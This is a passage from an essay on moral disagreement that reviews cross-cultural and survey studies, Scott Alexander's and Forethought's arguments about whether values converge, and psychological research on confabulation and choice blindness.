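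Fitzpatrick points out that by blaming the townspeople, the Chinese students seem to have accepted that someone had wronged the innocent man. Both groups may value individual liberty and social harmony but weigh them differently, so they could agree on every fact and every value in the story and still reach opposite verdicts. For example, if a riot would kill 20 people, a student who thinks framing an innocent man is as bad as 10 deaths will approve of framing him, and a student who thinks it is as bad as 100 deaths will not.

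In 2013, C. D. Meyers argued that people in disputes like these agree about moral values, so their disagreements should not trouble a moral realist. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a dissertation from the University of Notre Dame, argues that this defence of realism fails. Whoever is right about realism, people could continue to weigh the values differently.

Fraser and Hauser prefer a different example. Linda Abarbanell and Hauser found that rural Maya in the Mexican state of Chiapas don't judge a harmful act worse than a failure to act that causes the same harm. On this view, poisoning a neighbour is no worse than silently watching him drink from a poisoned cup. Urban Maya living nearby and Western internet users thought the act substantially worse. This looks like more than a difference in weights, because one group gives no weight to a distinction that the others consider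 important. But the rural Maya view could still be a derived rule. In a village where everyone depends on their neighbours, people may treat neglect as seriously as attack because it does as much damage.

### Comparing many societies

Measuring how widely people differ requires comparing more than two groups. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016), H. Clark Barrett and colleagues questioned 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and two were Western, one urban and one rural. Participants judged stories in which someone did harm, such as taking another person's property, either on purpose or by accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, intention made a major difference to the judgments in some societies, including both Western ones,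 and little or none in others.

The study measured how much weight people give to intentions compared with outcomes. Despite the study's title, that weight may not be fundamental. On the Fijian island of Yasawa, where intentions mattered relatively little, people consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking. In *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies* (2019), Rita McNamara and colleagues found that Yasawans normally judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm, but that the order reversed after a short exercise that got them to think about thoughts. The islanders' usual verdicts seem to depend partly on a rule about what to pay attention to.

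For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could win admiration because it showed that the thief feared no one.

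The agreement is impressive, but it covers only pro tanto judgements. Ruth and Omar both think it is good to help one's own group, and they still disagree about the aid budget. The study didn't test what people think a judge should do when his brother is on trial, where loyalty to relatives conflicts with duty to the group. It also can't show which of the seven are first principles. One society might value bravery for its own sake, and another only because brave people defend the village. Ethnographers usually report a society's prevailing view, so they may miss people who reject it.

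In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that national values had moved further apart. The gap grew most for values of tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, became more alike.

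Most of these survey questions concern derived values or opinions on particular issues, such as whether divorce is justifiable or whether children should learn obedience. A mother may want her son to be obedient because the streets are dangerous, and change her mind if they become safe. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values, which suggests that some of the differences come from people's circumstances. Their findings do count against the idea that trade, travel and mass communication will by themselves bring everyone's values together, but they don't show whether values would converge under ideal reflection.

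### Disagreement among moral philosophers

Moral philosophers, unlike most employers or villagers, have spent years thinking about the foundations of ethics, and Leiter argues that they come closest to ideal conditions. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 1,785 philosophers about their views. About 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even if they would have the best results. About 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person. Respondents could choose more than one view.

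Of the four large studies, this one comes closest to measuring first principles, because the theories give different accounts of what ultimately makes an act right. Yet the same philosophers largely agreed about some practical issues: around three-quarters thought capital punishment impermissible, and around four-fifths thought first-trimester abortion permissible. They may share these views because they move in similar social circles, or because their theories don't function as their first principles. A philosopher who accepts deontology because it fits her conviction that framing innocent people is wrong may be surer of the conviction than of the theory, and would change the theory if the two conflicted.

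Another difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), is that philosophers have described their method of reflection so vaguely that it is hard to tell who has applied it competently. Parfit thought secular ethics too young for its disputes to show much. Singh concludes that even widespread and lasting disagreement among expert moral philosophers is no problem for realism. But none of this is evidence that philosophers will agree. The survey at least shows that training, time and familiarity with the opposing arguments have not been enough to produce agreement so far.

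### Alexander's argument that most differences are shallow

In *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), Scott Alexander argues that people are too quick to blame quarrels on differences in basic values. He was answering writers who saw their political opponents as moral aliens with whom they could have at most a truce.

Foreign aid is also Alexander's main example. Some people say on principle that their government should spend nothing abroad, and others say that foreigners should count equally with fellow citizens. Alexander replies that almost nobody acts on either principle. He has never heard people who say foreigners count equally seriously propose moving most of Medicaid's budget, which pays for health care for poor Americans, to clinics in Africa, where each dollar would do more good. Some people who say they oppose all spending abroad have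 given money after foreign disasters, or wanted the government to. He pictures opinions on aid as a bell curve, with a few consistent people at each end and everybody else in between, partly drawn to both views.

He also thinks people often follow whichever pull is more convenient. By his account, half the American liberals who couldn't understand why anyone would oppose immigration had opposed it themselves ten years earlier, and Republicans had been much friendlier to immigrants in 2002 than in 2010. He doubts anyone switched because of something they learned in a philosophy class.

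Much of the evidence fits this picture. Curry and colleagues found that nearly all the societies they studied approve of the same kinds of behaviour, and the Chinese and American students seem to have shared the same values, though they traded them off differently. Alexander's argument is also a good reason to doubt Omar's claim that he gives foreigners' interests zero weight. If Omar gave money after a tsunami in Japan, he probably does give their interests some weight and has misdescribed his own values.

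But the argument doesn't show that the remaining differences are shallow. Alexander accepts that a gradual difference in values is still a difference, and that people may have to fight over the aid budget because it has to be a specific number. The differences may also be harder to change than he suggests. Bates's finding that impartial beneficence is partly heritable, if it holds up, is hard to reconcile with the idea that people's leanings mostly follow convenience.

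Another of Alexander's examples can support the opposite conclusion. Two men both care more about their wives than about strangers, and give a little money to the poor in Africa. The first treats his feelings for his wife as an exception and concludes that everyone should help all people equally. The second treats the donation as the exception and concludes that people should put those closest to them first. Alexander thinks these principles matter little, because the men behave in the same way. But reflection is supposed to make people's values more coherent. If each man brought the rest of his life into line with his principle, they would end up much further apart than they began. Full information might stop one of them from doing so, but nothing in the example guarantees it.

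Alexander does admit to a few fundamental disagreements of his own. He and a former girlfriend agreed on about 99% of political and social questions, but she thought it was good to create extra happy people and he didn't. They argued about it perhaps a dozen times and came no closer to agreeing. He would also accept the extinction of half of all species in exchange for something useful, provided they were obscure snails and sponges. This horrifies some environmentalists who agree with him about every practical issue. These disagreements were easy to identify because the people involved agreed about nearly everything else. Other people may have just as many fundamental disagreements but not notice them among their disputes about facts.

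In Slate Star Codex's *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018), Alexander suggests how shared instincts could turn into different values. Punishment, for example, discourages crime. Most people don't work this out, but they feel angry when someone wrongs them. They may explain the anger by the idea that justice is out of balance until the criminal is punished. Eventually, they may want criminals to suffer even if it prevents no further crime. He says people differ in how far they go in this process. Southern honour fits the pattern well if it began as a way to protect cattle and some people now value it for itself.

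Alexander then notices that every value may have begun this way, which is a problem for his own argument. He imagines one man who wants murderers to suffer for its own sake and another who wants to preserve Yellowstone National Park. The second man's love of nature may be left over from an instinct for finding food, and he can't explain why that instinct deserves more respect than the first man's. Concern for suffering may also have begun as a way of winning friends and allies. Alexander concedes that this makes fundamental differences start to sound plausible again. He is right, since a wish for revenge can become a first principle even if everyone's values grew from the same instincts.

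### What the evidence can't show about ideal reflection

None of these researchers could observe ideal reflection, and Fitzpatrick thinks this undermines Doris and Plakias's argument. He relies on a psychological model by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, in which children absorb their group's norms without noticing and later apply them in quick, emotional judgements. People can also reason slowly about morality, but they rarely do. Many realists think people discover moral truths through reflective equilibrium, a slow process of adjusting their judgements about cases, their general principles and their other beliefs until everything fits together. Fitzpatrick thinks the employers' and students' answers are only the starting point of that process, so they are poor evidence about where it would end.

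The same doubt applies to evidence of agreement. The favourable judgements that Curry and colleagues collected were also mostly unreflective, and people might abandon some of them after careful thought. Someone who reflected for long enough might decide, for example, that deference to superiors has no value.

Another weakness of surveys, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy*, is that they may reveal what people believe their views are, or what they suppose the experimenter wants to hear. The cortisol test avoids this problem, but it measures a stress hormone rather than a moral judgement.

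Researchers would also have to decide which influences on judgement count as errors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement reports that philosophers have not settled this. Many regard emotion as a distortion, while others think it can help people see what matters. If a southerner's anger at an insult is a distortion, ideal reflection would remove it and perhaps his belief in honour. But if the anger helps him see that the insult matters, the calm northerner may be missing something. The entry suggests that any confident estimate of how much disagreement would survive ideal reflection is premature until philosophers agree on which influences are errors.

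Doris and his co-authors think it is up to realists to show that southerners would change their minds if they were vividly aware of the facts, while Fitzpatrick thinks Doris and his co-authors have more work to do. A better experiment might not settle this. Suppose researchers gave Chinese and American students all the relevant facts and ten years to discuss the framed man together. If the students came to agree, one group might just have absorbed the other's culture, which Fitzpatrick accepts would not be convergence on the truth. If they still disagreed, a realist could say ten years was too short.

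## How could nonessential differences grow into foundational ones?

People like different food and music and want different kinds of life, and hardly anyone thinks that full information would or should change this. One argument starts from these harmless differences and tries to reach the conclusion that fieldwork and surveys couldn't establish. It extends what most people already accept about tastes to the values they hold most basic:

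1. Rational beings can keep different tastes and ideals of life without any of them making an error.
2. No sharp line separates tastes and ideals of life from first principles.
3. So rational beings can also keep different first principles without error.

### Testing the argument by extension

The conclusion so far is true but not very interesting, because a love of chess can be a first principle, and people who find the game dull aren't mistaken. The argument matters only if it also applies to foundational values, the ones people use to judge each other.

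The first premise seems right, but it is about people who differ, and the argument needs a conclusion about people who disagree. The beer drinker and the wine drinker want different things for themselves, and both can be satisfied at once. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill animals for food wants other people to stop too, so she can't be satisfied while her neighbour eats steak.

The second premise also seems right, since a love of wilderness can gradually turn from a taste into a standard for judging others. But no sharp line separates short people from tall ones either, and that doesn't make short people tall. The argument needs a further premise, that if one difference involves no error, then a slightly more serious one doesn't either. A moral realist can reject this premise and say that mistakes begin somewhere between disliking opera and enjoying torture, even if she can't say exactly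 where.

A more awkward problem is that tolerating a difference may depend on a deeper agreement. Suppose Ruth spends her Sundays at the opera and Omar his at football. Neither objects to the other's choice, because both think adults may choose their own pastimes if they harm nobody. Then a man moves in who believes music corrupts the soul and wants the opera house closed. Ruth and Omar can't treat this as one more taste, because he rejects the principle that lets them tolerate each other's. If most tolerance works like this, a society's variety in lesser values is evidence that its members share a basic one.

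But people can tolerate a difference without sharing a foundation. Omar may leave Ruth alone because he doesn't care what she does on Sundays. Others may do so because they think only God should judge her, or because they want to avoid a quarrel. The philosopher John Rawls built a theory of political stability on roughly this kind of agreement, in which people behave alike for different reasons. So the fact that people tolerate a difference is weak evidence about whether they share a foundation.

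The argument by extension therefore fails as a proof, and the consistent Caligula is a better argument that such disagreement is possible. The second premise of the argument by extension is still useful, because if there is no sharp line between a taste and a foundational value, a person or society could move from one to the other by small steps.

### From a preference to a demand on everyone

*Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (Rozin, Markwith and Stoess, 1997) describes moralisation, the process by which something morally neutral takes on moral significance. The paper's clearest American example is smoking. It used to be a personal preference, but evidence that smoke harms bystanders connected it to the belief that people shouldn't harm each other. Governments and companies then began to restrict smoking, and individuals felt entitled to rebuke smokers.

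They studied vegetarians instead of testing this account of smoking. Some people avoid meat for their health and others for moral reasons, so they could compare a preference with a value when the behaviour was much the same. In 1987, they collected questionnaires from 119 people who were reluctant to eat meat, and excluded the 15 who kept kosher. Of the rest, 36 had started avoiding meat for moral or ecological reasons but not for health, and 26 had started for health but not for moral or ecological reasons.

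Everyone rated 20 possible reasons for avoiding meat. The moral vegetarians had acquired more reasons of other kinds. They scored an average of 28.5 out of 45 on the nine reasons that the researchers classed as neither moral nor health-related, against 24.9 for the health vegetarians. They were also more disgusted by meat. One question asked how much people would like a favourite soup if a drop of meat broth too small to taste fell into it.

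The researchers expected moral vegetarians to dislike the taste, smell and look of meat more, but they found no reliable difference. This fits Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals, since someone can come to think eating bacon is wrong while still liking it.

The study was small. Rozin and colleagues reported that moral vegetarians refused a wider range of animal foods, but a team planning to repeat the study recalculated this result and found that the original data didn't support it (Nuijten, 2025, *Replicating the moralization of vegetarianism*). A reviewer of their plan confirmed the recalculation and pointed out that some of the supposedly nonmoral reasons, such as the idea that killing and eating animals makes people more violent, could well be moral ones.

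The questionnaire also couldn't show whether disgust leads to moral objections or follows from them. If disgust came first, people who are easily disgusted should eat less meat. *Disgust sensitivity and meat consumption* (Fessler, 2003) reports the opposite in a survey of 945 adults, which suggests that the disgust usually comes later.

Rozin and colleagues say that moral vegetarians are troubled by other people's meat-eating, but their results don't include a measure of this. Research on moral conviction fills part of the gap. In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) divide attitudes into preferences, conventions and moral imperatives. The rule against driving on the left, for example, is a convention because it applies in the United States but not in Britain. The researchers ask people how much their feelings about an issue are connected to their core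 moral beliefs, rather than deciding in advance which issues are moral, because one person may hold as a preference what another holds as a conviction.

In a combined analysis covering 21 issues, people with stronger moral convictions believed more strongly that their position was objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and that it applied in all times and places (0.44). People with strong convictions also sat further away from someone they thought disagreed with them. In economic games that imitated political bargaining, they took tougher positions and compromised less. When they were sure a defendant was guilty, they thought his death was equally fair whether vigilantes killed him or he was executed after a fair trial.

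These are roughly the marks of a foundational value, because people who hold a moral conviction tend to apply it to everyone. But the correlations are far from perfect. A correlation of 0.50 means conviction accounts for only a quarter of the variation in how strongly people see their position as objective.

Moralisation doesn't seem to require a new argument. Skitka and colleagues report that in studies that followed people over time, strong emotion about an issue predicted later increases in conviction more reliably than beliefs about harm did. *Attitude moralization*, by Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt, also concludes from two experiments and a field study that moralisation is probably not rooted in perceptions of harm. If so, two people could start with the same preferences and facts, have different emotional experiences, and end up with different convictions without either reasoning badly.

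Even so, a new moral conviction isn't necessarily a new first principle. Someone who condemns smoking because it harms bystanders is applying an old principle to a new case. Meat grown from cells, without killing an animal, would be a good test for moral vegetarians. For those who would happily eat it, avoiding meat is a derived value. Others might refuse it and still condemn people who eat it, even after accepting that it harms no one. For them, avoiding meat would have become a foundational value. The finding that moral vegetarians gather extra reasons suggests one way this could happen, since people who hold a value for several reasons can keep it after the original reason no longer applies.

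### When small differences of weight grow

Two people's priorities can also diverge without either person acquiring a new value. Suppose Nina gives happiness a weight of 0.6 and achievement 0.4, and her sister Clara does the reverse. Nina takes an easy job and spends her evenings with friends, while Clara trains as a surgeon. Each enjoys what she has become good at and surrounds herself with people who admire it.

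If the weight of each sister's favoured good starts at 0.6 and moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 1 each year, after ten years it will be 1 − 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.86. The gap between the weights the sisters give happiness will have grown from 0.2 to 0.72. Clara may have thought Nina a little lazy at the start. She may now think that Nina is wasting her life, in which case she is using achievement as a foundational value.

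The rate of change in this example is invented, and habit can also have the opposite effect. An exhausted surgeon may come to value happiness more. But good reasoning doesn't guarantee that the sisters' values will grow closer again.

Yes-or-no decisions can also make a small difference look like a clash of principles. In Ruth and Omar's country, where aid would do ten times as much good as spending at home, a citizen with a weight of 0.11 will vote for aid and one with a weight of 0.09 will vote against it. They nearly agree, but they will join opposite campaigns, and each will probably hear mostly from people on their own side.

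### What happens when people have more options

Almost everyone wants to be healthy, reasonably rich and free to run their own life. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that this agreement is a poor guide to the future, because these goods are means to many different ends. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying desires matters will both build hospitals. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the two will want different things. The first might aim for a life of unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, in which the second would see almost no value.

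MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would form an accurate view of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. They call such an outcome "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". Reasonably good conditions exclude disasters such as extinction, as well as early decisions that nobody can later undo. This convergence requires more than agreement in belief or desire, because people must also be right.

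The sisters can illustrate the argument. Suppose there are 100 units of resources. Each of the first 10 units produces 1 unit of happiness and 1 of achievement, as a hospital might. Each of the other 90 produces 2 units of happiness or 2 of achievement, but not both.

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, or the reverse, each sister values each of the first 10 units at exactly 1. If those were all they had, they would never need to discover that they differ. Now suppose Nina controls all 100. She puts the last 90 into happiness, which gives 190 units of happiness and 10 of achievement. To her, this is worth 0.6 × 190 + 0.4 × 10 = 118, the most she could get. To Clara, it is worth 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 10 = 82, when her own best plan would have been worth 118. The loss grows quickly as their weights move apart:

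| Weight on favoured good and on the other | Best plan's value to the sister who chooses it | Its value to the other sister | Share of the other sister's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 118 | 82 | 69% |
| 0.86 and 0.14 | 165 | 35 | 21% |
| 1 and 0 | 190 | 10 | 5% |

More powerful technology hardly changes the result when the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, but makes it worse for Clara when they are 1 and 0. If each of the last 90 units produced 20 instead of 2, Nina's plan would still give Clara 67% of her best in the first case, but about half of 1% in the second.

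The result also depends on each sister wanting the hundredth unit of happiness or achievement as much as the first. Suppose instead that each extra unit mattered less than the last, with the value of each good rising as the square root of its amount. With the milder weights, Nina would choose about 138 units of happiness and 62 of achievement, and Clara would get 92% of the value she could have had. So greater wealth causes serious conflict only if people's wants are hard to satisfy and they favour very different things. If neither sister controlled all the resources, they could also divide them or trade.

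Forethought's argument therefore depends on real disagreements being more like the bottom row of the table. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to think they are. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want the greatest possible total of happiness, could still disagree about what happiness is, which experiences have the most of it and what sort of brain produces those experiences most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a few experiences are worth far more for the resources they use than nearly all the others, so people who choose slightly different ones could each regard the other's future as mostly wasted.

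Some of these questions are factual, such as which brain produces a given experience with the fewest resources, and full information would settle them. But it would settle which experience is best only if there is a moral truth about that. If there isn't, two utilitarians could state the same first principle and still want very different worlds.

### Why reflection might not bring people back together

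Present agreement may also be partly a result of pressure. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy until the US government forced the Church to give it up. In 1890, the Church's president reported a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People may well come to sincerely hold values they adopted under pressure, but this kind of convergence isn't evidence that reflection would have led them to the same values.

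People have also done very little reflecting so far, so their views may be close only because they haven't had time to diverge. Forethought suggests treating reflection as an at least partly random walk. If two people start at the same spot and each take 100 one-metre steps in random directions, they will typically end up about 10 metres from the start and 14 metres from each other. After 10,000 steps, those distances will be about 100 and 141 metres.

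This comparison leaves out anything that might draw the walkers together. If each walker were pulled a tenth of the way back towards a common point before every step, they would typically stay about 2.3 metres from it, however long they walked. Good arguments or a shared human nature could draw people's principles together in the same way. Whether they do is the question in dispute, and a random walk that leaves out this pull can't settle it.

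MacAskill and Moorhouse consider several reasons for more optimism, including that much moral disagreement comes from mistakes about facts or logic, which very capable AI advisers could correct. They accept this but expect people with different starting points to reach different conclusions even without such mistakes. Many people might also ask only for advice that took their religion or loyalties for granted, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

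Another reason for optimism is the spread of liberal values over the last few centuries. One reply is that people with modern values will naturally see history as progress towards those values. The trend may have depended on which countries industrialised first or won the major wars, or on economic conditions that won't last.

Third, everyone might agree to promote whatever experiences attract the minds that have them and to prevent whatever experiences repel them. Forethought finds this interesting but points out that people value hard exercise and sad films, which they often don't find attractive in that simple sense. Finally, some readers expected that, after reflection, they would want other people's wishes to be satisfied too. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare these readers to a six-year-old who is sure that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. This comparison seems to dismiss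 them too quickly. A wish to see others satisfied is common and doesn't require agreement about what satisfies them, so it could make many remaining differences harmless. But it wouldn't help with someone who wants to control how other people live.

In their view, the existence of moral truth wouldn't guarantee convergence either. The truth might be so strange that people would refuse to act on it, or avoid learning it in case it changed what they wanted. For example, a man may suspect that after many years of reflection he could no longer justify spending more on his wife's birthday than on a stranger's, but he may well buy her present anyway.

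Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), which Forethought cites, examines the idea that people ought to pursue whatever an idealised version of them would want. Carlsmith imagines a vastly enhanced version of himself, called Galaxy Joe, and asks why he should follow the wishes of a creature so unlike him. He also argues that a person could be idealised in many ways, which may give different answers. If value depends on people's attitudes, he argues, nothing independent of those attitudes determines which way is right.

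Carlsmith's point raises a problem for the idea of ideal reflection. Suppose Omar could spend a century living among the people his country's aid would reach, and then a century studying the history of his own town. He might give foreigners' interests a weight of 0.05 after doing these in that order, and 0.5 after doing them in the opposite order. If he has all the facts and makes no mistakes either way, there is no single answer to what he would value on reflection, or to whether his disagreement with Ruth is fundamental, since he would agree with her after only one of the two orders. A realist can say that at least one order must have distorted his judgement, but she has to explain how without assuming which weight is correct.

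### How a foundational difference can become a private one

Values can also stop being demands on other people. Rozin and colleagues call this "amoralization" and give American attitudes to divorce and marijuana as examples. Religion in Europe is a well-known historical case. In the sixteenth century, many Catholics and Protestants thought that a false religion endangered people's souls and that a good ruler should suppress it. Today, most Europeans would be shocked if their government punished someone for attending a particular church.

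Religious toleration came in stages. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let princes of the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own territories, but most of their subjects had no such choice. England's Toleration Act of 1689 let many Protestants outside the established church worship in their own way, but excluded Catholics and anyone who denied the Trinity.

John Locke defended toleration in *A Letter Concerning Toleration*, published the same year. He argued that force can make a man attend church but can't make him believe, and that worship without belief does not please God. Someone who still thought his neighbour was headed for hell could accept this argument. But it relied on beliefs about God that both sides shared, and Locke refused to extend toleration to atheists because he thought promises and oaths couldn't bind them. Locke's example suggests that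 tolerating one difference often depends on agreeing about another.

People can also give up coercion without giving up a foundational value. In 1965, the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom, while still holding that the one true religion is found in the Catholic Church. A Catholic who accepts both claims thinks that her Protestant neighbour is mistaken but that nobody may force him to change. Her faith becomes a nonessential value only if she stops thinking him mistaken, as many Europeans have. Some of them no longer believe in God, so they changed a belief about the facts as well as the way they held a value.

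The change is not always permanent, either. In 1598, Henry IV of France gave Protestants limited rights of worship in the Edict of Nantes. His grandson Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685, and perhaps 200,000 Protestants fled the country.

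## Are evolved beings poor at justifying what they do?

In his edict of 1685, Louis XIV said that most French Protestants had already become Catholics, so the old protections no longer served any purpose. He may have believed this, since his officials kept sending him lists of converts, but he also wanted a kingdom with only one religion. Historians can't tell from the edict alone which reason moved him. It is similarly hard to tell whether a disagreement is fundamental, because much of the evidence consists of the reasons people give for their views.

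The complaint that evolved creatures are poor at justifying what they do could mean that they misreport the causes of their acts, that they cannot state principles that fit their judgements, or that they cannot give their principles any ultimate ground. Someone can fail in one of these ways but not in another. For example, a judge may know exactly which rule led her to a verdict but have no idea why anyone should accept the rule. All the evidence comes from humans, since no other evolved species explains itself in words.

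### What people say caused their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't tell what influenced them. In one study, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

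In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers hoped that these words would make them think of Tide. Across eight such tests, memorising the words raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Students remembered the words but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Some of them were probably right, since about half of those who gave the expected answer would have done so without memorising the words.

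The most striking mistake concerned a college teacher with a European accent. Some students watched an interview in which he was warm, and others watched one in which he was cold and rigid. His looks, mannerisms and accent were the same in both, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. They said these features had made them dislike him, when their dislike had made the features irritating.

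Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by inferring a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the process that led to the choice. These explanations are right when the real cause is also an obvious one. The researchers admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in daily life. But the researchers were no better than their subjects at guessing which influences would matter.

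Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, defend the people who chose the stockings. Shoppers usually look at things from left to right, and these shoppers may have preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. Because the pairs were identical, this rule would lead them to choose the last one. If so, a shopper is correct to say that she was judging quality, and position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to a woman who views one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. It would be odd to say that Thursday had unconsciously influenced her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related point, that a person can be aware of her own decision-making without being aware of what triggered it.

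This seems a fair defence of the shoppers, but not of the students who blamed the teacher's accent. Newell and Shanks also cite other evidence that people know something about their own reasons. In later studies, people's reports predicted their responses better than observers could. In another test, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 charts showing how much weight different doctors had given to factors such as age and cholesterol, and picked the three they thought were most like their own. Their picks included the right chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

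Some patients with brain damage provide clearer cases of confabulation. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, so that the left half of his brain saw a chicken's claw and the right half saw a snowy scene. Asked to choose matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow. When the researchers asked him why he had chosen those pictures, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

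He seems not to have realized that he was guessing. But the two halves of most people's brains constantly exchange information, so we can't tell from this case how often anyone else invents reasons. Psychologists needed a way to catch people with ordinary brains giving a reason that couldn't be true.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found that people can give reasons for choices they didn't make. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. In 3 of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the woman they had rejected, such as praising dark hair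 after choosing a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a woman who wasn't smiling. On average, people explained the false choices as confidently and in as much detail as the real ones. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that researchers have since found the same effect in various domains.

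People might care more about their morals than about photographs of strangers. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park in Sweden to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current issues, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. When they turned the page over the back of the clipboard, a slip of paper bearing some of the statements stuck to the clipboard and exposed new versions underneath. In one, for example, "forbidden" had become "permitted". The ratings were unchanged. The researchers then asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them.

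Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversed opinions, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. People who thought they had strong moral views noticed no more of the reversals than anyone else. Those who had given a statement an extreme rating were more likely to notice its reversal, but they still missed about a third of them.

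This seems to count against the idea that people have settled principles and know what they are, but many of the statements were about trade-offs. One was about whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity, and most people care about both. Someone who values both privacy and safety can argue sincerely for putting either one first. His arguments describe values he really has, even though they don't explain the rating he gave. Ruth and Omar might do the same with two statements about foreign aid, and we would learn little from their answers about how they weigh the values involved.

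The effect also may not change what people do. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar trick that magicians played on 56 people in Buenos Aires a week before a presidential election. The participants noticed 40% of the 131 altered answers. The magicians then added up each person's answers, including the false ones, and told them that their opinions favoured the other candidate. Nobody who had already picked a candidate switched, although voters in an earlier Swedish experiment had. In a larger online version, people were less confident of the altered answers even when they didn't ask to correct them.

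Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, raise a more serious doubt, which is that people may notice the swap and not mention it. The researchers showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a computer, swapped eight of each person's choices, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time, but correctly picked out 84% after they were told about the manipulation. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned. Ten people hadn't mentioned any swaps, and nine of them had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

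The evidence was weaker when the researchers used black-and-white faces, as many of the earlier experiments had. The 23 people in that test later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. So people probably miss some swaps, but fewer than first reported.

Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they knew they hadn't chosen. This shows how readily people produce a reason when asked for one, though it isn't confabulation, because the participants weren't sincere. Researchers who consider only what participants say can't easily tell politeness from self-deception.

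### Judgements without a principle to match

People can also make consistent judgements without being able to say what makes them consistent. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three principles:

- Harm that someone causes by acting is worse than harm they allow by doing nothing.
- Harm that someone uses as a means to a goal is worse than harm they foresee as a side effect.
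- Harm that involves touching the victim is worse than harm that doesn't.

The researchers compared people's verdicts on stories that differed in only one of these respects, and asked them to explain their verdicts. People generally mentioned the difference between acting and doing nothing, and whether there was physical contact, but not the difference between a means and a side effect, although it affected their verdicts too.

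In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues used a large online survey to look more closely at that last difference. In two of their stories, a runaway train is about to kill five people. Ned can send it round a loop of track, where it will hit a heavy man whose body will stop it. Oscar can send it round a similar loop, where a heavy object will stop it, but a man standing in front of the object will die. The outcomes are the same, but Ned's plan depends on the man being there and Oscar's doesn't. About 56% of people said Ned may divert the train, and 72% said Oscar may. These patterns varied little with gender, age, education or religion, but most people couldn't give a justification that accounted for their verdicts.

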